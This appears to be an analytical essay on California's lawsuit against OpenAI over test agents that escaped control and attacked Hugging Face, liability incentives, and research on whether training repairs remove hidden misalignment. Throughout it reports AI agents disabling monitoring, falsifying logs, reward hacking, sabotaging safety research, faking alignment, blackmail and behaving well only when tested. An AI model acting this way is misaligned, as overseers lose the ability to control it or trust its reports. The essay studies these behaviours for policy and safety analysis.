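OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The incidents weren't necessarily all attacks, since an agent can escape its instructions without attacking anyone. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious most of them were. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

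### What California claims and what it wants

The first claim is public nuisance. In California law, a nuisance is roughly anything that harms people's health or interferes with their comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It becomes public when it affects a considerable number of people at once. A factory whose fumes drift over a town is a standard example. California Attorney General Bonta argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

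The second claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety. It had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that it didn't follow its internal policies.

California wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to give up profits from the risky conduct and pay $2,500 per violation. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the title of the complaint doesn't mention them.

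The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted as one, and $1 billion if the court found 400,000. The deception claim is about statements, and courts can find many violations in those. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many brochures and other materials. Nobody knows whether a judge would treat a blog post about safety as one violation or as thousands.

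Surrendering profits may be a weaker threat than it sounds, because OpenAI has been losing money on its operations and the state would have to show which gains came from careless testing. But OpenAI probably couldn't use insurance to cover whatever it did have to surrender, because California's supreme court held in *Bank of the West v. Superior Court* (1992) that companies can't insure against having to return money they gained through unfair competition.

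The court order probably matters most. In the earlier example, OpenAI lost about $333 million for each month it delayed a model that would raise its revenue by 10%. If OpenAI sees a one-in-ten chance of an order delaying such a model by a month, avoiding the order is worth about $33 million to it. That would pay for a lot of work on test environments and monitoring.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

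A damages suit requires a victim's loss. Hugging Face could sue for the cost of repairing its systems, and OpenAI would then owe roughly that cost, however much worse the next escape might be. Weil's near-miss damages would make OpenAI pay for that larger risk as well. In a nuisance suit, the plaintiff instead asks the court to order the defendant to reduce the risk.

California has used nuisance law this way before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint hazards from homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The money was not for compensating children who had already been poisoned. The companies later settled for $305 million.

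The same reasoning could in principle apply to a latent disposition. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its bookkeeping agent altered logs under audit, and the developer deployed it widely anyway. Customers could not sue for damages until the agent caused a loss, but a state could ask a judge to step in. This partly answers the claim that lawsuits correct only harms that have already left evidence. But the state must first learn about the disposition, and California acted only after agents had attacked another company.

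Even if California wins, the order may do more to contain the models than to change them. A judge has to write an order that OpenAI can follow and a court can enforce. An order to disconnect the test environment from the internet, or to have a person review alarms within an hour, would meet that standard, but an order to make the models honest would not. Better containment would still protect other companies.

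Bonta does complain about the models themselves, alleging that they "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge could order OpenAI to test a model for these tendencies, and to show the results to an outside expert, before giving its agents more access. Such an order would put pressure on OpenAI to improve the models' dispositions as well as the controls that contain them.

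### What the state still has to prove

No court had ruled on any of this by early December 2026. To win its nuisance claim, California must show that OpenAI's testing interferes substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights. It must also persuade the judge that the danger continues.

The evidence of danger to the public at large is mostly prediction. Barmann reports that the state fears for power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, but the agents are not known to have disrupted any of these. Courts can be sceptical of claims based on fear alone. In *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeal court rejected a private nuisance claim by property owners who feared that fuel tanks at a nearby airport might explode. Bonta has a better argument than they did, because OpenAI's agents have already misbehaved, apparently dozens of times.

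Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what society gains from it. According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. OpenAI's lawyers would have to make a similar argument. It is a better defense of AI in general than of running dangerous tests with poor oversight, because OpenAI could presumably have had most of the benefits without being careless.

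Some courts are also reluctant to extend nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. OpenAI is in a worse position on this point because it was running the agents itself when they attacked, which makes it more like a factory that emits fumes than a drug company.

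On the deception claim, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. OpenAI could reply that it was describing its aims in general terms and never promised to prevent every escape.

OpenAI has publicly responded that California is singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, The Straits Times reports. This is a poor legal defence, because a factory can't excuse its fumes by pointing to other factories, and if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI should have seen it coming. It is more reasonable as a complaint about policy, since an order against one company could help rivals that take similar risks, while a statute would bind them all. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive AI bill in Congress, which has not passed.

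OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it has strengthened its safeguards since July, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. These steps could make its tests safer. They could also help it in court, because a judge may refuse to issue an order against past conduct that is unlikely to happen again.

### Iowa's separate count

A month earlier, in October, eight states, including Iowa, had sued OpenAI, mainly over child safety and misleading claims about ChatGPT. All eight raised concerns about rogue agents, but Bernard and Hendrix single out Iowa for bringing a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count could survive even if a judge dismissed the claims about children.

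Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had been pursuing the matter since the summer. In August she led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) criticised OpenAI for never confirming that its isolated environment really was isolated. Such a check is inexpensive and easy to explain to a judge.

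Opsahl reports that Iowa sued under its consumer fraud act. If the count on testing also rests on that act, the act may fit it poorly, because Hugging Face was not a consumer whom OpenAI had deceived. Nuisance law is a better fit for an attack on a bystander. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida also pleaded public nuisance when it sued in June, but its suit was over ChatGPT as a product and asked for damages as well.

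### Whether the suits punish companies for looking

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI also supplied the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and the eight states had already used its statements about Hugging Face. Another developer might conclude that it should publish or investigate less.

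Those are different decisions, and a developer could have reason to make one but not another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the fault would create a 10% chance of $500 million in liability. Looking for the fault costs $2 million, and fixing it costs $5 million. Publishing the findings would lead to lawsuits costing $20 million.

| What the developer does | Expected cost |
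| --- | --- |
| Doesn't look | $10 million |
| Looks, fixes any fault and keeps quiet | $3 million |
| Looks, fixes any fault and publishes it | $7 million |

This developer has good reason to test its system, but it would rather not publish the results. If the law made it publish, it would still test. But if the lawsuits after publication cost $40 million instead of $20 million, testing and publishing would cost $11 million on average, and the developer would do better not to test. A duty to publish can therefore discourage testing unless there is also a duty to test.

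The discouragement applies mostly to problems that only the developer can see. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim noticed it first. But when agents disable a company's internal monitoring, there is no outside victim to complain. Such cases also reveal the most about a model's disposition before it does serious harm.

### When a later repair counts as evidence

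The rule against using later repairs to prove fault already protects companies that fix a problem after an accident. California applies it to negligence claims but not to strict product liability claims.

That exception comes from *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A man was injured when his off-road vehicle went over the edge of a canyon road, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox housing. The manufacturer later switched to a stronger iron. The state's supreme court let the jury hear about the switch, because it didn't expect a mass producer to put off a repair for fear that it would be used as evidence.

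The reasoning is persuasive for a product with millions of users, since each day's delay exposes more of them to the defect. It is less persuasive for an internal test environment, where another escape may be unlikely in any given month. *Ault* may not apply to California's suit over the agents anyway, because the suit isn't a strict product liability claim. OpenAI's better safeguards could still be used as evidence for other purposes, for example if the company argued that stronger isolation had been impossible.

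The protection has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it covers only repairs made after the harm that the suit is about. If a developer tightens its test environment after one escape and a worse escape follows, a claimant in the second case can use the earlier repair to show that the developer knew of the danger. Second, federal courts have often held that the rule doesn't cover investigations or reports, because finding out what went wrong is not a repair. The rule therefore gives a developer less protection if it publicly explains why a safeguard was necessary than if it adds the safeguard without comment.

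### Protected reporting and the cost of concealment

One solution is to let developers report problems without giving claimants evidence to use against them. Aviation and medicine already have similar protections. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations, and claimants generally can't use those analyses in court, though patients can still use their medical records.

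An AI version could protect a developer's analysis of a near miss while leaving the logs available to anyone the model had injured. In the example above, protection that halved the $40 million cost of lawsuits would make investigating and publishing worthwhile again. But a company could label every embarrassing document a safety report, so a legislature would have to limit the protection to prompt, complete reports and exclude companies that had been reckless.

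Supporters of liability can reply that developers don't need this much encouragement, because hiding a known danger is usually worse for a company than admitting it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Pinto, after evidence that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the car's fuel system. Secrets also get out through employees or discovery. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone reveals that the developer in the table kept quiet, and that it would then pay $100 million. Keeping quiet now costs $8 million, more than the $7 million it costs to publish.

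California's complaint gives this reply some support. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, but he also attacks the company for assuring the public that its tests were safe and for resisting subpoenas. If OpenAI had been more candid about its test environment before July, his case on deception would have been weaker, though his case on nuisance would not. But the threat of punishment for concealment affects only developers that already know of a problem, and it gives developers little reason to look for problems.

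The law also limits developers' choice about whether to disclose incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may fall outside that part of the definition. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer whose agents disabled its monitoring in that way would have to tell the state, even if its lawyers worried about creating evidence.

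## Whether fixing visible failures changes the underlying disposition

After a lawsuit or an embarrassing incident, a developer can withdraw the model or repair it. Withdrawal is the simpler case, because it changes which models people use without changing any of the models.

Suppose developers have 100 candidate models, 10 of which have a hidden misaligned disposition, and they withdraw every model that causes a traceable harm. If each ordinary model has a 20% chance of causing one, on average 72 of the 90 ordinary models stay in use. The misaligned share of the remaining models rises above the initial 10% if misaligned models are less likely than ordinary ones to cause traceable harm, and falls if they are more likely to.

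| Chance that a misaligned model causes a traceable harm | Misaligned models left | Ordinary models left | Misaligned share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 72 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 7 | 72 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 72 | 11.7% |

In the last row, the misaligned models behave well wherever somebody would notice harm, so they outlast the merely careless ones. In general, withdrawals multiply the odds that a surviving model is misaligned by

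(1 − a) / (1 − b)

where a is the chance that a misaligned model causes a traceable harm and b is the chance that an ordinary one does. The share falls only if a is larger than b. The effect also compounds. After ten rounds at the same rates, the misaligned share would be 2.8% if a is 30%, and 38% if a is 5%. Even at 5%, the number of misaligned models drops from 10 to about 6, but someone choosing among the survivors is much more likely to get one.

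The table should place Weil's clinical-trial AI, which deceives people in both small and large matters, near the top and the bookkeeping agent that behaves until an audit at the bottom.

Developers usually retrain a faulty model instead of scrapping it, and retraining could remove a hidden disposition along with the visible fault. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes an AI's motives, gives a reason to doubt that retraining always does. Training favours whatever motives produce high-scoring behaviour, and very different motives can do so. A model that tells the truth because it is honest gets the same score as one that tells the truth because lies score badly. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the two models could act very differently once in use. Experiments are needed to find out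 how often this happens.

### Evidence that bad behaviours share a cause

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. Afterwards, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding.

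In a control experiment, researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had requested the code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. That model showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. The first model therefore seems to have generalised a willingness to harm the user, which only its examples implied.

This is good evidence that one disposition can cause many kinds of misbehaviour. Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

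But the effect is less uniform than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early usually avoids emergent misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the narrow task. It also finds that only 5 of 15 affected cases had both emergent misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so "bad behaviour" may have several causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

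If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might too. The best evidence comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They mixed in a small number of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. The resulting model beat an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and sycophancy. It was also harder to corrupt with harmful fine-tuning afterwards.

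When the researchers trained the model only on conversations about health, it also improved on tests of deception and cheating in other fields. Families are suing OpenAI over dangerous medical advice. If the company responds by training its models to be more honest and careful about health, the benefit may extend well beyond medicine.

However, the training rewarded general traits in difficult situations, which is more ambitious than correcting the particular answers someone complained about. Broad interventions also don't always work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on about 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in fictional scenarios. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to those documents, but when tested as an agent, it was no more aligned on average than a model trained without the documents, or even one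 trained on stories about AIs that choose badly.

### Repairs that stop where the training stopped

Anthropic published the clearest example of a partial repair in November 2025. Its researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. For instance, a coding model might stop the tests before they can fail. Models that learned to cheat this way during reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. They sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their developers' goals.

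The researchers then gave the models standard safety training based on chat conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer that heard only from unhappy chatbot users could well do the same training, see the same clean chat results and conclude that the problem was fixed.

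Inoculation prompting worked better than chat training. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns to associate cheating with being a bad actor. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using the technique for its commercial models. Chat training removed the failure that users would see but left much of the disposition, so a developer that judged the two remedies by complaints alone could wrongly choose it over inoculation.

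Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to do things like frame a colleague for a financial violation. Inoculation prevented most of this, and so did closing the loopholes before training. The second result is encouraging because developers might close loopholes anyway to make a coding product reliable. But another outside team found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so developers can't assume it will work on every model.

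Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before it learned to cheat, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model came to say this itself, even when challenged. After learning to cheat, however, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). This suggests that asking a model about its values is a poor way to check whether a fix has worked.

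Some repairs can hide misalignment from ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers in ordinary conversation. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, including some that were harmful in ways unrelated to recipes. They found the same pattern after training on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o passed the ordinary tests almost perfectly but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to fill in a code template.

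Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding cue. That was still about ten times the rate without the cue, and it could mean many failures for a company with millions of users. A developer also has to know the cue to test for it, and a clean set of results would give them no reason to ask about fishing.

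A repair must also survive later training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught an open-weight OpenAI model to follow a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming tests. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through, it answered 60% of them, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution. By the end, the two were about equal. The constitution mainly changed how the model justified its harmful answers. The model taught the constitution first reasoned that its rules didn't apply in 92% of those answers, compared with 34% for the other model.

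Developers wouldn't deliberately reward harmful answers, but a flawed grader can reward cheating by accident. A company under commercial pressure also keeps training its models to be more capable long after it has dealt with a complaint.

### Training against covert behaviour

Most of the experiments so far tried to undo a fault that researchers had introduced. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of faults that had arisen in OpenAI's own models. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately underperforming. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

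Developers trained models against dishonesty in some situations and the improvement carried over to others, which appears to support the optimists. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the improvement also weakened only slightly when the models had further training in other skills. However, the models sometimes recognised the tests. In its reasoning, o3 occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment", and such thoughts affected how it behaved. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect models behaving more cautiously when they thought they were being tested.

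A March 2026 follow-up by OpenAI traced where this reasoning came from. During o3's training in general capabilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although nobody had trained it on such tests. The researchers also looked for a wider habit they call metagaming, or reasoning about how somebody outside the task might grade or monitor it.

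One of their tests, which closely resembles the bookkeeping agent's situation, pressures the model to falsify logs to avoid a penalty. Late in capabilities training, o3 falsified them 95.2% of the time and showed metagaming in 54.9% of cases. In the released version, those figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model has been fixed or has stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. This matters a great deal to anyone who plans to give the model real accounts.

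The same researchers warn that if developers repeatedly turn failures found in use into tests, and train the model until it passes, training may keep favouring models that are good at working out what someone is checking. Lawsuits could add to this problem, because each new complaint would add a test. The risk is still mostly in the future, because metagaming was rare in real use, at about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies that OpenAI sampled.

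*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish a model that shares its developer's aims from one that only seeks a good grade. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, one describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and the other a grader that rewards honesty. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

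| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in capabilities training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capabilities training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest or very dishonest depending on which it predicts will score well. If a lawsuit led its developer to reward honesty, complaints would fall, and the developer could easily mistake that for a change in the model's underlying disposition. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI sold, but they support the worry that ordinary training can teach a model to do whatever its grader rewards. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight.

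Højmark and colleagues also suggest that the usual remedy, training against a bad action, might only correct the model's beliefs about what the grader wants in that setting. They note that the 2025 training against covert actions generalised significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders. Apollo Research, in *Scheming research*, accepts that visible misbehaviour is falling in the leading models but questions whether this means they are becoming aligned. That is a fair reading of the results, though none of this evidence shows that the improvement is mostly pretence.

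### Sycophancy as the best case for the optimists

Flattery is the most promising test of the argument from lawsuits, because it is a general tendency and plaintiffs have targeted it directly. Software can block a forbidden phrase, but a flattering reply usually looks harmless on its own, so the developer has to retrain the model to fix the problem. A model that tells users what they want to hear is also already putting approval ahead of truth, which seems close to the disposition that people fear in more powerful systems.

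Training can reduce sycophancy. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model improved on tests of sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in small models, including a tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagreed. For every fault, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

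The evidence that sycophancy shares a cause with worse behaviour is weaker. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers trained models to be more sycophantic. The models became more likely to recognise tests, but misaligned behaviour rose by less than five percentage points. Reducing sycophancy may therefore also have little effect on other misaligned behaviour. This is consistent with the results of Jagadeesh and colleagues, who trained many good traits at once, any of which could have reduced the deception.

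It is also unclear how much developers have reduced flattery in practice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that flattery was widespread in leading systems and harmed users' judgement about their relationships with others. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic research that found sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, but few people sue over bad advice on either. Measurements can also conflict. The SycEval benchmark ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while the ELEPHANT benchmark ranked Gemini as the least.

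If a developer worried about lawsuits starts using graders who mark down flattery, a model that mainly seeks approval might learn to be candid, or it might learn that these graders prefer criticism. Users would be better off either way, but only learning to be candid would make the model more trustworthy when nobody is grading it.

### What a developer would choose to fix

A developer facing lawsuits over a model's answers has roughly three options. It can add an output filter, which checks each answer and blocks the bad ones. It can train the model on the failures people have reported. Or it can change the training objective, which is what the model is rewarded for across all its answers. OpenAI would be changing the objective if it gave less weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, as would any developer that penalised confident wrong answers to reduce hallucination.

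A filter does not change the model's disposition, but it can still prevent harm whatever the model's motives are, provided it detects the harmful answer.

Training on reported failures changes the model, but perhaps not by much. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In staged situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar situations, it still misbehaved 15% of the time. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to 1% with nearly three times as much data.

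Training on near-copies of the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company sold, had been trained this way. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

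Training on conversations in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better than training on near-copies of the tests. Although the conversations looked nothing like the tests, 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of them did as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also improved in the broader audit. The reasons given in the examples mattered more than their resemblance to the failure. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents about their intended character that they trained on beforehand. An outsider who examined only the fine-tuning would miss the difference.

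Anthropic's progress on blackmail hasn't solved the wider problem. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from several companies in simulations and found four other kinds of failure, including secretly altering code. They searched hard for bad cases, so their results are weak evidence of how common these failures are.

A developer that cares only about its costs will compare the three options by the lawsuits they prevent. The next table uses invented figures for a company that can pick one option. Each total is the cost of the fix plus the remaining expected liability, in millions of dollars.

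| Response | Cost | Reported harm prevented | Total if liability starts at $10m | Total at $100m | Total at $200m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Output filter | 1 | 70% | 4 | 31 | 61 |
| Training on reported failures | 3 | 85% | 4.5 | 18 | 33 |
| Changed objective | 15 | 95% | 15.5 | 20 | 25 |

The company does nothing when its expected liability is below about $1.4 million, and it buys the filter when liability is between that and about $13 million. It trains on reported failures when liability is between $13 million and $120 million, and changes the objective only above $120 million. At $10 million per death, reaching $120 million would take twelve deaths a year that lead to full payment. OpenAI's present exposure is probably somewhat below $120 million, so on these figures it would train on reported failures. Changing the objective costs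 more partly because it affects every conversation, and some customers may prefer the old behaviour, as GPT-4o's admirers did.

The choice depends on the price of the deeper fix. If a changed objective cost $5 million instead of $15 million, the company would prefer it once expected liability passed $20 million. Research is moving toward cheaper fixes. Kutasov and colleagues needed far less data for their general ethical advice than for near-copies, and each method that Chen and colleagues' agents tried took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. But those models were small, and a leading developer would also have to check that a new objective didn't damage a product with hundreds of millions of users.

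Chen and colleagues also found that improvements made by targeting only one benchmark didn't generalise. Their agents succeeded when they had to improve on three to five different tests of the same fault at once. Facing one lawsuit is something like having one benchmark to satisfy, while facing claims from many kinds of user is like having several. Varied lawsuits might therefore push developers towards more general repairs than a series of nearly identical ones.

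Even then, the table counts only reported harm, so a changed objective would save the company the same amount whether it removed a hidden disposition or left it in place. The company could find out which had happened only by running tests unlike the ones it trained on, and it has the reasons already described not to run them.
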